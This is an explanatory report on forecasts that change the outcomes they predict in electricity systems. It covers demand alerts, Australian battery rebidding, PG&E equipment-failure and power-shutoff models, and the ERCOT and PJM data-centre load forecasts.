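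Using hourly load data from the summers of 2013 to 2024, Metcalf estimated that alerts lowered Concord's load by 0.714 MW, or roughly 2%. In 2022, a cut of that size in the right hour was worth $77,056 to the utility. Its alerts had covered the right hour in 11 of 16 years, so the expected saving is about $53,000, and the programme costs almost nothing.

The main threat to this estimate is that the utility sends alerts when it expects load to be high. Comparing hours with and without alerts could make the emails seem to increase demand, so a statistical model has to predict what load would have been on those hot afternoons without the alerts. If its predictions are 2% too low, the estimated effect disappears, and if they are 2% too high, the effect doubles. Averaging over many alerts reduces random errors but not a consistent one, such as failing to account for air conditioners already running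 at full power. A nearby town without alerts could serve as a comparison, but its utility would have the same reason to start an alert programme.

Concord, like a small customer in Texas, can ignore how its own actions affect when the regional peak occurs. It could not do so if every utility in New England sent such alerts, and Metcalf warns of unproductive competition. He finds that most of Concord's gain comes from shifting costs to other utilities, as happens when large users in Texas avoid charges.

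Texas has also asked the general public to conserve electricity. Golding counts 11 conservation appeals in 2023 and none in the summer of 2024, when more solar power and batteries were available (*Solar, battery capacity saved the Texas grid last summer*). Comparing demand in the two summers would not show what effect the appeals had, because other conditions also changed. The heat was less intense in 2024, and average wholesale prices from June to August fell from $97 to $28 per megawatt-hour, so some large users had less reason to cut back. Comparing days with and without appeals in 2023 would have the same problem as in Concord, because the operator issues appeals when the grid is under strain.

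An appeal can also move demand to other hours, as PG&E's control of air conditioners did. Cal Advocates' chart for 6 September marks a second snapback at 9 pm, when the Flex Alert expired. It did no harm in California because the worst hours had passed, but an appeal that ended too early could create a new peak.

### Why a forecast price spike may vanish

Power station and battery owners react to price forecasts, as customers do. *Balance of Power*, a study by Prakash, Bruce and MacGill, examines this process in Australia's National Electricity Market, where it is unusually open.

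The market operator, AEMO, sets a price every five minutes in each of five regions. Owners offer their power in up to ten price bands. They must fix the band prices by 12:30 pm the day before, but they can move megawatts between bands until seconds before AEMO calculates the price. They must give a reason for each such change, called a rebid, and a change in the forecast price is an acceptable reason.

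AEMO produces its price forecasts, known as pre-dispatch, by running the latest offers and its own forecasts of demand and renewable output through a modified version of the program that sets the real price. It publishes five-minute prices for the next hour and half-hourly prices up to the end of the next trading day. Prakash argues that these are not strictly forecasts, because one of their purposes is to make owners respond. A high forecast price gives the owner of an idle power station a reason to start it, and once the owner offers that power, the next forecast is lower.

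An invented example shows how quickly a forecast price spike can disappear. AEMO expects demand of 10,000 MW. Owners have offered 9,900 MW at A$300 per megawatt-hour or less, and the next power available costs A$12,000, so that is the forecast price. Ten batteries of 20 MW each are on offer only at A$14,000. Each owner sees that selling 20 MW for five minutes at A$12,000 would earn A$20,000, and moves the battery's power to a low price band to be sure of a sale. Together they add 200 MW of cheap supply, so the price drops to A$300 and each battery earns A$500.

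If only four of the ten had moved, cheap supply would have been 9,980 MW and the price would have stayed at A$12,000. Each owner's best choice therefore depends on the others' offers, which stay secret until the next day. If the owners see the new A$300 forecast in time, they may all withdraw their power to save it for later, bringing back the spike. Prakash notes that repeated forecasts and rebids need not converge. The price jumps when supply falls just short, as load jumped in the earlier example where a fixed 3 GW cut left no correct forecast.

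### Forecast errors and automated bidding

Prakash counted pre-dispatch errors of at least A$300 per megawatt-hour. They were fairly rare from 2012 to 2017, apart from some months in 2016. They became more frequent from 2018 in forecasts made up to a day ahead, and from 2019 in those made up to two hours or 15 minutes ahead. Many of the errors were forecast price spikes that did not occur, as one would expect if owners respond to high forecasts. But in the last 15 minutes, a large share were cases where prices were much higher than forecast.

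In New South Wales in 2021, the final price sometimes differed by A$10,000 to A$15,000 from a forecast published three to five minutes earlier. AEMO had forecast demand almost perfectly in many of the intervals with large errors, so something must have changed on the supply side. Sudden breakdowns happen only occasionally, so Prakash suspects rebidding.

Owners submitted between one and three million rebids in June of each year from 2013 to 2018, about 4.5 million in June 2020 and 46 million in June 2021. Seven batteries accounted for roughly 13% of the 2021 total, more than 52 gas turbines did. Prakash attributes part of the growth to automated bidding software, which can rebid far faster than a human trader. Rule changes ahead of the move to five-minute settlement in October 2021 also contributed. It is a hypothesis that this software added to the forecast errors. Rebids and errors rose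 over the same years, but the study did not trace particular errors to particular bidders. Automated bidding also does not necessarily involve machine learning.

Batteries have since become more important, setting the Australian price nearly a third of the time in the first quarter of 2026, according to ESS News' *Batteries are setting prices, but long-duration storage will define the market* (2026). While a gas plant's offer depends largely on its fuel cost, a battery's depends on what its owner expects to earn by holding the charge until later. When a battery sets the current price, that price therefore partly reflects a forecast of later ones.

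### What the errors cost a battery

To measure the cost of these errors, Prakash simulated 100 MW batteries operating in New South Wales during 2021. Every five minutes, the simulation used the latest pre-dispatch prices to plan charging and discharging up to 15 hours ahead, then carried out only the first five minutes of the plan. It calculated revenue from the actual prices. The table compares this revenue with what a battery could have earned if the whole year's prices had been known in advance.

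| Time to discharge fully | Revenue lost | Revenue lost after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 62–64% | 46–48% |
| 1 hour | 40–43% | 30–33% |
| 4 hours | 15–20% | 6–11% |

The adjustment removes losses that a real owner could probably avoid by rebidding, such as losses from charging during an unexpected price spike. Small batteries lose the most, presumably because they must pick the right few intervals to discharge in, while a battery that can discharge for four hours can cover a whole evening.

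Planning further ahead helped, and a four-hour horizon provided most of the benefit. California's experience also suggests that a longer horizon helps. On 6 September 2022, batteries there discharged unusually heavily between 1:30 and 4:30 pm, before the most dangerous hours. Cal Advocates suspects that the market software, which had a horizon of only one hour, had not yet accounted for the evening.

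The simulation uses recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the simulated battery does, so it does not measure how acting on a forecast would change the price. In some intervals, an extra 100 MW would have removed the price spike. The battery with perfect foresight benefits most from the fixed prices, so the benchmark is probably too generous and the losses may be overstated. Because prices are fixed, the results also do not show what would happen if every battery used the same plan.

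Owners can also plan for forecast errors. In a 2022 case study, *Risk-Averse Self-Scheduling of Storage in Decentralized Markets* tests schedules against 100 possible price outcomes, drawn from the differences between pre-dispatch and final prices in 2019. Other owners' rebids helped produce those differences, so the method accounts for how they typically reacted in 2019. It becomes less reliable as more batteries arrive and those reactions change.

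### Self-influence, ordinary error and strategy

A price can differ from its forecast for at least three reasons. First, AEMO may have misjudged demand, wind or sunshine, or a power station may have broken down. Second, owners may have responded to the forecast itself, as the ten small batteries did. Third, an owner may have rebid to influence the price.

If one company owned all ten batteries in the same invented market, moving the full 200 MW would bring the price down to A$300 and earn it A$5,000 in five minutes. Moving only 90 MW would leave cheap supply 10 MW short of demand, keep the price at A$12,000 and earn A$90,000. The company sees the same forecast as the small owners, but its best strategy is to make the forecast come true, so a price spike that arrives as forecast does not prove that nobody reacted to the forecast.

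An analyst could begin to separate these causes by rerunning the pricing program with different inputs. Using actual demand and renewable output with the original offers shows the effect of ordinary forecast error, while replacing only the offers shows the effect of rebidding. Prakash cites earlier research of this type, which found that changes in offers contributed more to large price errors than changes in demand or renewable forecasts did.

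Sometimes the fall in price can't be divided between lower demand and rebidding. Suppose demand turns out to be 9,950 MW instead of 10,000, and rebids raise cheap supply from 9,900 to 9,960 MW. Either change alone would have left demand above cheap supply and the spike in place, so the A$11,700 fall depends on both.

Owners also rebid because of breakdowns, private forecasts or plans they made the day before, so the effect of rebidding is not the same as the effect of AEMO's forecast. The reasons they submit offer some evidence, but "the forecast price changed" could describe either a simple response or a strategic one. Timing may be better evidence, because if rebids cluster just after AEMO publishes a forecast and move in the direction the new price would suggest, the forecast probably prompted them.

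Prakash proposes that AEMO stop accepting rebids about five minutes before delivery, except after a technical fault. The rule would also serve as a test, because if the extreme last-minute price swings then became rarer, late rebidding had probably caused many of them. Responses to earlier forecasts would continue, so forecasts would still affect the prices they predict.

Machine-learning forecasts of price spikes face the same difficulty. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the chance that an Australian price would rise above A$600 within an hour, using AEMO's forecasts among its inputs. They compared it with AEMO's forecasts alone, converted into probabilities based on how often similar forecasts had come true. This conversion already allows for forecast spikes that usually don't happen. If three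 in four don't, a forecast spike becomes a 25% chance.

In a back-test on data from July 2022 to July 2024, the model's average squared error was 3.7% lower than that of the converted five-minute forecasts and 6.3% lower than that of the half-hourly ones. The advantage over the five-minute forecasts was uncertain in periods the researchers had not used to tune the model. Adding information that a language model extracted from AEMO's market notices did not improve the one-hour forecasts.

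As with other backtests, these scores might not hold once owners acted on the new model. If many of them released power before each predicted spike, fewer of those spikes would occur, and the model would appear to give false alarms.

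## Equipment failure, storm outages and wildfire shutoffs

When a utility replaces a transformer because a model predicted that it would fail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right, and the record shows only that no transformer failed there. Electricity markets differ in that they still record a price when battery owners respond to a forecast price spike and it disappears. Utilities act on forecasts of failures and outages in four main ways, which leave different evidence.

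| Action | What it changes | What the utility can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing equipment | Number of failures | Condition of the removed unit |
| Trimming trees | Number of faults, over months or years | Faults on lines not yet trimmed |
| Placing repair crews before a storm | Length of outages | Number of faults, almost unchanged |
| Switching lines off | Fires, and faults that need a live line | Wind damage on the dead lines |

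### How failure models are built

The older approach is survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of failure changes with age. Its main difficulty is incomplete histories. In *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009) studied an energy company's fleet whose records began in 1980. For a transformer still in service, they knew only that its lifetime would exceed its current age, which statisticians call a censored observation. Transformers that failed before 1980 were missing from the records, which makes old units look more durable than they were without a correction. Hong and colleagues fitted a lifetime distribution and used it to predict each transformer's remaining life and the number of failures across the fleet.

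Failures may also be too rare to model. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has recorded few major failures since 1989 among its instrument transformers, which measure voltage and current on high-voltage lines. *Use of survival analysis and simulation to improve maintenance planning* (2023) therefore counts a failure whenever a corrective work order took a unit out of service. This definition provides more data, but it makes the count depend partly on how thoroughly crews look for faults. Recorded failures have increased significantly in recent years, and it is unclear from work orders alone whether this reflects worse equipment or better reporting.

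*Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes the machine-learning models that the Californian utility PG&E uses to predict equipment failures on its local network during the wildfire season, from June to November. Separate models cover transformers, fuses, poles and other equipment, using features such as age, weather and corrosion. PG&E multiplies the resulting chance of a fire by the fire's likely consequences, and planners use the result to decide where to work first.

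PG&E tests the models on data withheld from training. The transformer failure model has an AUC of 0.77, up from 0.63 for the previous version, so it ranks a transformer that failed above one that did not 77% of the time. Its average precision is only 0.0121, which means that roughly one in 80 transformers on a list of the riskiest failed, averaged over lists of different lengths. Even a useful ranking can have low precision when failures are rare, and about 1,960 transformers fail in an average wildfire season.

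The models for capacitor banks, protective devices and fuses use equipment failures from the same years, 2016 to 2022, for both training and testing. As with ERCOT's long-term models, a good test result therefore does not show how the models would perform after PG&E changed its maintenance in response to their predictions.

### Five hundred flagged transformers

Suppose a model flags 500 of a utility's 10,000 transformers. If the utility did nothing, 20% of the flagged units would fail during the year, along with 1% of the other 9,500. That makes 100 failures among the flagged units and 95 among the rest. The model's precision, the share of flagged units that fail, is 20%. Its recall, the share of all failures that it flagged, is 100/195, or 51%.

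The utility replaces 400 of the flagged units, chosen at random, and none of the new ones fails that year. Of the 100 flagged units left in service, 20 fail. The model's score depends on how an analyst treats the 400 replacements.

| Treatment of the 400 replaced units | Failures among flagged units | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as non-failures | 20 of 500 | 4% | 17% |
| Leave them out | 20 of 100 | 20% | 17% |
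| Assume they would have failed at the same rate as the 100 left | 100 of 500 | 20% | 51% |

Counting them as non-failures makes a good model look almost useless. Leaving them out corrects the precision but not the recall, because it drops 80 failures the model correctly predicted. To correct both, the analyst has to count each of the 100 remaining units five times.

If the utility replaced all 500 flagged units, it would prevent 100 failures, but an analyst who counted the replaced units as non-failures would calculate zero precision and zero recall.

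### Replacing the worst units first

Few utilities would choose units at random. Suppose crews inspect the 500 flagged transformers and replace the 400 in the worst condition. Of those 400, 24% would have failed, compared with 4% of the 100 left in service. The utility prevents 96 failures, compared with 80 under random selection, and only four flagged units fail.

If the analyst counts the replaced units as non-failures, precision falls to 0.8% and recall to 4%. The flagged units then appear to fail less often than the unflagged ones (0.8% compared with 1%). A model retrained on this record could predict a lower risk of failure for transformers because they are old or corroded, just as the updated medical score underestimated a drug's danger.

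Analysts can treat a replaced unit as a censored observation, like the transformers still in service in Hong and colleagues' data. For each month, they divide the number of failures by the number of original units still in service. A unit replaced in June counts until June and then drops out. This method assumes that the replaced unit, if left in service, would have had the same risk of failure as the remaining units with similar recorded features.

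That assumption can hold even if the utility replaces risky units first, as long as it chooses them by a recorded score. Suppose 250 of the flagged units have a high score and a 32% chance of failure, and 250 have a lower score and an 8% chance. The utility replaces 225 of the first group and 175 of the second. Of the 25 high-scoring units left, eight fail, and of the 75 lower-scoring units left, six fail. Pooling them gives a failure rate of 14%, which is too low. But the rates within each group are still 32% and 8%, and applying them to the original 250 units in each gives 80 + 20 = 100 failures, the number expected if the utility had replaced nothing. If the utility had replaced every high-scoring unit, the analyst would have no data on that group's failure rate.

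The method fails if crews choose units by signs that nobody records, such as an oil leak or an unusual hum. In the example where crews inspected the units and replaced the 400 worst, an analyst who did not know what they had seen would assume that all 500 had the 4% failure rate of the units left in service. She would estimate 20 failures without replacement, when the true number is 100. A more sophisticated survival model would not help, because the data do not include what the crews saw.

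A utility can reduce this problem by recording what inspectors see and dismantling the units it removes. Damaged insulation would show that a transformer was deteriorating, though not when it would have failed. Leaving a few randomly chosen units in service would give a direct estimate of the failure rate, but would risk outages and fires.

### What PG&E counts as a failure

PG&E's training data include outages, fires that caused no outage, some emergency repairs and damage that patrols found after wildfire shutoffs. They leave out faults that inspectors had already found, because PG&E needs to know exactly when each failure happened to match it with the weather. So a transformer that an inspector catches just before it fails does not count as a failure.

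Capacitor banks, which help control voltage on long lines, may show how maintenance affects a model. The model that predicts their failures has an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. PG&E inspects the banks every year and has no backlog of replacements, and its working theory is that this maintenance makes the remaining failures harder to predict. That is plausible, because inspectors would remove units with visible wear, and the failures that still occur would have less obvious causes. However, the model for protective devices such as line reclosers did no better, with an AUC of 0.51, and PG&E says it needs to better understand why those devices fail. Both types fail only about 45 times a season, so the models have little data to learn from, although the model for switches reached 0.69 with even fewer failures.

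PG&E does correct its data for one of its own interventions. On days when forecasts indicate a high fire risk, it changes the settings on its protective devices so that they cut power faster after a fault. This causes more outages but fewer fires. To estimate how many events would have occurred without these settings, PG&E uses

corrected events = observed events / (1 + f × α),

where f is the share of the season's days when the settings were on and α is the fractional change in events that they cause. In PG&E's example, the settings are on for 15% of days and raise the number of events by 10%, so 10 observed events become 9.85. PG&E estimated α by comparing circuits that had the settings with circuits that did not.

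The formula assumes that events would otherwise be spread evenly over the season, but PG&E uses the settings on the most dangerous days. Suppose the settings are on for 15% of days and prevent 60% of the fires that would start on those days, but 40% of the season's fires would have started then. If PG&E observed 10 fires, the formula would estimate 11 without the settings, but the correct number would be about 13. PG&E says the correction has little effect so far, because only the 2021 and 2022 counts need it, but that it will matter more as new seasons are added.

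Predictive maintenance also leads to claims about fires it may have prevented. In May, PG&E (2026) announced a monitoring centre where machine-learning models search sensor and smart-meter data for signs of trouble. In Nevada County, California, a model identified a possible wiring fault. A worker found melted insulation at a transformer, and crews replaced it. PG&E says a fire there could have burned 17 acres and caused up to $1.4 million in losses. It counts 17 potential ignitions intercepted in 2025 and 1,484 "good catches" since the start of that year.

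The melted insulation is good evidence that the model found a real fault. It is weaker evidence that a fire was prevented, because in PG&E's failure data only about 1% of transformer failures during the wildfire season start a fire. The chance was probably higher for this transformer, but PG&E's loss figure describes what would follow an ignition, not how likely one was.

### Storms: faults and hours without power

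Storm forecasts are easier to check because a repair crew waiting nearby does not stop a tree from falling on a line. Suppose a storm causes 200 faults that each take one crew three hours to repair. With 20 crews, the last repair finishes after 30 hours and the average fault lasts 16.5 hours. If the utility brings in another 20 crews because of the forecast, the last repair finishes after 15 hours and the average fault lasts 9 hours.

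If the utility acts on the forecast, the predicted 200 faults will still be correct, but the predicted average outage of 16.5 hours will be wrong. An analyst should therefore score a storm model mainly on the number of faults, and score its predictions of outage length only alongside a record of how many crews were available. The peak number of customers without power is a less reliable measure than the fault count, since crews may reconnect some customers while the storm is still cutting off others.

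Outage length depends on whether crews can reach the damage as well as on how many crews there are, so extra crews help less when access is poor. A storm in February 2026 cut off power to more than 9,000 PG&E customers in and around Calaveras County, according to myMotherLode's *Relief From Lingering Outages In Arnold Coming Soon* (2026). Late that month, about 1,500 customers near the town of Arnold were still without power, most of them for more than a week, because fallen trees and poor access slowed the crews.

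PG&E also has an outage model that responds to hourly weather. Each year the company retrains it on data from every hour since 2008, including more than 650,000 outages, according to PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The inputs include wind speed, tree height, the age of poles and past outages at each location. Slides published by ESIG show that PG&E also produces a daily outage forecast for its local network.

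Tree trimming changes the number of faults, so it can make such a model out of date. PG&E gives recent years more weight in training to capture the effects of trimming and stronger equipment. But a model that relied only on past outages could direct crews away from a line just because they had recently trimmed the trees there. Including tree height should help the model distinguish a line with few trees from one where crews have to keep cutting them.

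The published tests of PG&E's seasonal models don't show whether the models predict the right number of faults, which a storm planner needs to know. The model for fallen wires, which cause about 1,000 failures in a wildfire season, has a test AUC of 0.76, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks risks. Doubling every predicted probability would not change the AUC, but a utility that used the doubled predictions to plan for a storm might call in twice as many crews as it needed. A better test would leave whole storms out of the training data and compare the predicted and actual number of faults in each one.

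### Switching lines off

In dry, windy weather, a broken power line can start a large fire. California's utilities switch off lines that they consider too dangerous, which they call a Public Safety Power Shutoff. PG&E first checks for minimum conditions, such as sustained winds above 19 mph and relative humidity below 30%. It then uses two machine-learning models to estimate

chance of ignition = chance of an outage × chance of ignition if there is an outage.

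PG&E combines the result with the chance that a fire would become catastrophic. It may also switch off a line, even one that is unlikely to fail, if simulated fires there spread quickly with long flames.

Wind can still break a power line during a shutoff. Crews have to inspect the line before they restore power, and the damage they find shows some of what would have happened without the shutoff. Forecasters can use this damage to roughly check the outage forecast. They can't test the ignition forecast for those lines, because a line without power can't start a fire.

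The inspection can also miss faults. Wires that the wind blows together may spark when they are live, but can touch without leaving a mark when the power is off. PG&E's failure data include about 108 faults from wires touching in an average wildfire season, and about eight of them start fires. A branch might also brush against a dead line and fall to the ground before the patrol arrives.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires utilities to count damage and hazards in their report on each shutoff (*SED Template for PSPS Post-Event & Lessons Learned Report*, 2026). PG&E defines damage as a problem that arose during the shutoff, probably because of wind, and needs repair. A hazard is something that might have caused damage, sparks or a fire if the line had been live, such as a branch hanging in the wires.

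On 17 and 18 May 2026, PG&E switched off 31 circuits serving 4,583 customers. Wind gusts in the area reached 73 mph. Patrols found a broken crossarm, a broken insulator, a ground wire that had come loose from a pole with a bird's nest on it, and a balloon on a line. PG&E counted the balloon as a hazard and the rest as damage.

| Shutoff | Damage and hazards found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | More than 80 | PG&E statement carried by YubaNet (2020) |
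| August 2021 | At least 10, of which at least 4 could have started fires (preliminary) | PG&E |
| September 2021 | None | PG&E |
| May 2026 | 4 | PG&E |

These counts do not show which forecasts were most accurate, because the shutoffs differed in size and weather. A shutoff may also have been reasonable even if patrols found no damage. If each of 31 circuits had an independent 5% chance of damage, patrols would find no damage about 20% of the time.

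### From damage to an avoided fire

To estimate what a shutoff prevented, PG&E simulates a fire from each point where patrols found damage or a hazard, using the weather there at the time. In PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS*, company meteorologist Strenfel says that the simulation leaves out firefighting and that "we don't know for a fact that this would have caused an ignition". In one earlier case, a wire had come loose from its insulator near Burney, in northern California, and the simulated fire burned about 4,700 acres.

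The simulation estimates how a fire would spread if one started. To estimate the number of fires avoided, PG&E would also have to weight each damage point by its chance of ignition. In its statement on the September 2020 shutoff, the company said that any of the more than 80 cases could have led to a wildfire. In August 2021, it identified a risk of ignition in at least four of the first ten cases.

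PG&E's failure data give a rough idea of how likely the four points found in May 2026 were to start fires if the lines had stayed on. In an average wildfire season, about 4% of structural failures and 22% of electrical failures of poles and other supports start a fire. If each point had a chance within that range, the shutoff prevented between 0.2 and 0.9 ignitions on average, and the chance that it prevented at least one was between 15% and 63%. The dry wind probably made ignition more likely than the seasonal average, while the faster protection settings would have made it less likely. A balloon may also be more or less likely to start a fire than a broken crossarm.

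### Objections to the estimates

An estimate of avoided fires also leaves out the harm done by the shutoff itself. Technosylva, which supplies PG&E's fire simulations, analysed the damage from the October 2019 shutoff in a report published by the CPUC. The company warned that the simulations show what might have happened, not how the shutoff affected people. It gave the same warning in its analysis of the 2019 shutoffs by San Diego's utility.

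The CPUC has since required utilities to weigh these harms against the benefits. PG&E calculates a ratio of the two for each circuit, and in May 2026 the benefit exceeded the harm on all 31. To estimate the harm, it uses earlier blackouts to predict deaths from the length of the outage, then adds the financial cost and the loss of service. For the benefit, it uses the largest number of people and buildings that simulated fires reach. If PG&E does not also multiply this by the chance of ignition, the ratio treats the fire as being as certain as the power cut.

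The simulations used in the ratio cover only eight hours. PG&E says this can significantly understate the risk, so its meteorologist may recommend switching off a circuit even when the ratio is unfavourable. Critics of the utilities' wildfire plans also argue that the eight-hour limit shifts the estimated risk towards lines near towns and underestimates fires that start in remote areas and grow for longer before reaching homes.

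Outside scrutiny of the results is limited. The CPUC says on its web page *PSPS Post-Event Reports*, where it publishes the utilities' reports, that it has not reviewed or evaluated their post-season data submissions.

The rules for shutoffs also change, which makes it harder to compare damage counts over time. Southern California Edison adopted a new risk formula and new wind triggers in 2026 and warned that shutoffs could become more frequent and longer, according to CBS News' *SoCal Edison says Public Safety Power Shutoffs "could happen more frequently"* (2026). If the utility now switches lines off in milder weather, patrols should find less damage per shutoff even if its forecasts are as accurate as before.

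### The shutoffs of October 2026

PG&E carried out two shutoffs in quick succession in October 2026. The first cut power to about 10,400 customers in five counties, according to CBS News' *PG&E eyes another Northern California power shutoff after weekend PSPS*. As it ended on a Monday, PG&E warned that a second might affect about 30,000 customers. By Thursday afternoon, more than 68,300 customers in 25 counties were without power, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns*. Shutoffs affected about 18,000 customers in all of 2025 and more than 2 million in 2019, according to PG&E (2026).

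Some residents complained that the forecast wind had not arrived, according to KTVU's *PG&E power shutoffs enter day 2, early restoration possible*. PG&E replied that the line serving a house can run through much windier areas miles away. Calm weather at the house is therefore poor evidence against the forecast, and wind measurements along the line and patrol results would be better.

On 19 October, the latest report on PG&E's website covered a shutoff on 12 September, so there was no official damage count for the October shutoffs. The second October shutoff affected about 15 times as many customers as the one in May. If damage and hazards were as common per customer as in May, patrols would find about 60 of them, so a count of 60 would not show that the October forecast was more accurate than the May forecast.

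## Long-range demand forecasts and what gets built

Long-range forecasts influence demand mainly through investment, which takes years. A forecast of rising demand can persuade regulators to approve power stations and lines that let the grid serve new customers. It can also raise the price of generating capacity, which may discourage those customers.

AI affects long-range demand forecasts mainly as a source of new demand, not as a forecasting method. PJM expects peak load to grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Forecasters typically model ordinary load from weather and economic growth, then add large new customers based on connection requests and surveys of utilities. The California Energy Commission (2026) builds its data-centre scenarios this way, project by project,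 and says it is uncertain how many of the proposed projects will be completed.

### The Texas forecast for 2032

In April 2026, ERCOT forecast that peak demand in Texas would reach 367,790 MW by 2032. The record at the time was 85,508 MW, set in August 2023. ERCOT's base forecast for 2032, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and existing large loads, was 111,318 MW (Sinha, 2026, *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth*). The remaining 256,000 MW or so, 70% of the total, came from new medium and large loads that transmission companies had reported.

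ERCOT (2026) published the number with a statement from its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, that he expected less growth, and called the forecast "not a prediction of what will be built". New state rules required ERCOT to file the forecast, and Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026) attributes the likely overestimate to a new process that relies on utilities' responses. S&P Global reported that a year earlier ERCOT had cut a similar projection for 2031 from 218 GW to about 150 GW, and a commissioner had questioned the arithmetic.

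The April forecast also implied demand of 278,003 MW by 2029, about 180,000 MW more than the base forecast for 2026. Texas added 16,000 MW of generation in 2025, mostly solar and batteries. At that pace it would add 48,000 MW in three years, so demand could hardly reach the 2029 figure even if every customer were real.

Demand in Texas is still growing. Load reached 91,308 MW on 22 July 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. That was nearly 6,800 MW below the base forecast for the year, though large users may have caused part of the gap by cutting consumption to avoid transmission charges under 4CP.

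### Duplicate requests

Suppose a developer wants to build one 1,000 MW data centre and applies to connect it at three sites. If utilities report all three, the forecast is 2,000 MW too high. This error comes from an inflated input and would be the same if nobody read the forecast. A feedback loop arises only if the extra 2,000 MW changes what companies build or what customers pay, for example by justifying a line that later attracts a different customer.

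A forecast of a crowded grid gives developers a reason to apply for connections early and in several places, which adds requests to the next forecast. ERCOT was tracking about 410,000 MW of requests in April, according to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*, and more than 474,000 MW by August. Real demand, duplicates and fear of a long wait could each explain the rise.

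Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A developer who has also applied in Ohio or Virginia could still inflate the total. PJM's staff have suggested that utilities ask about duplicates and that large customers post financial security, Utility Dive reported.

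Forecasters can also compare requests with national totals. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, found that the data-centre growth PJM's utilities reported was about as large as forecasts for the whole country. It put the cost of a 1 GW data centre at about $30 billion, so the 32 GW that utilities had reported for 2028 would cost nearly $1 trillion.

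### What replaced the April figure

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's regulator two corrections. The first was a realisation rate. ERCOT would calculate what share of the data centre and similar load due by March 2026 had started drawing power, and scale down the requests accordingly. For example, if 10,000 MW had been due and 4,000 MW had arrived, the rate would be 40%.

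A realisation rate does not distinguish phantom projects from real ones that are waiting for a line. If grid delays caused half of the missing 6,000 MW, a forecaster using the rate would cut the forecast too far. Planners might then build fewer lines, which would leave more projects waiting and keep the next realisation rate low. Correcting for inflated requests could in this way make a forecast of slow growth self-fulfilling.

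ERCOT preferred the second option, which was to use the load in Batch Zero, its first group study of large customers. It argued that this load was a firmer starting point because the study would lead to a transmission plan that companies could act on. Using it would remove many speculative projects from the forecast, but would also make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. If ERCOT plans lines for the customers in the batch and the others cannot connect, load will tend to match the forecast regardless of what the excluded customers wanted.

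By late July, ERCOT was withholding official long-term forecasts while it reworked its method. Vegas gave state senators a figure of roughly 175,000 MW for 2032, less than half the April figure. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and paused approvals for data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. Officials said the pause could affect the next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

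ERCOT's provisional sorting in September, as National Law Review describes it, shows how much depends on the rules for counting.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Load requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load, the second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

These are requests, not forecasts of peak demand. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause, and its audit reports were due on 10 December.

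### From forecast to capacity price in PJM

PJM's market shows the first step of the loop more clearly. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations, and customers who can cut their load, to be available in a future year. It multiplies its peak forecast by a reliability factor to decide how much capacity it needs. A higher forecast raises that requirement, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers.

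The table combines figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Each delivery year starts in June.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Reserve margin | Data-centre load in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | Not given |
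| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 21,470 MW |

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions. Much of this comes from forecasts of data centres that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that unbuilt data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributed to data centres in the auction for 2027/28.

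These estimates compare the actual auctions with hypothetical ones without data centres. They are good evidence that the forecast raised prices, but a less reliable measure of what customers would have paid over several years. If prices had been lower, some owners might have closed old plants, which would have pushed prices back up. The $16.4 billion is also not the total cost to customers, because many suppliers own power stations or have fixed contracts.

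Data centres are not the only cause. For 2025/26, when the price rose ninefold, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power stations. For 2028/29, the requirement rose by about 3,600 MW, of which about 1,300 MW came from the higher load forecast and the rest from a higher reliability factor. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame errors in PJM's model for $12 billion of extra costs from 2025 to 2027, though they sell a rival model.

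### Higher prices, few new power stations

High prices have so far brought very little new supply. The 2028/29 auction, held in July 2026, ended 6,831 MW short of PJM's requirement, and new power stations and upgrades supplied only 525 MW. If high prices brought new supply quickly, a forecast of shortage would prevent the shortage it predicted.

The price cap is one possible reason, since it limits what a new plant can earn. PJM also held the auction 23 months before the delivery year instead of more than three years, which left little time to build. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, adds that investors are wary because they do not know how much data-centre load will arrive or how PJM will change its rules. In Texas, the head of a trade group for gas generators told The Texas Tribune that a reworked forecast would spur development because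 "we're going to know these projects are real". If investors do not believe a forecast, it may raise prices without leading to new construction.

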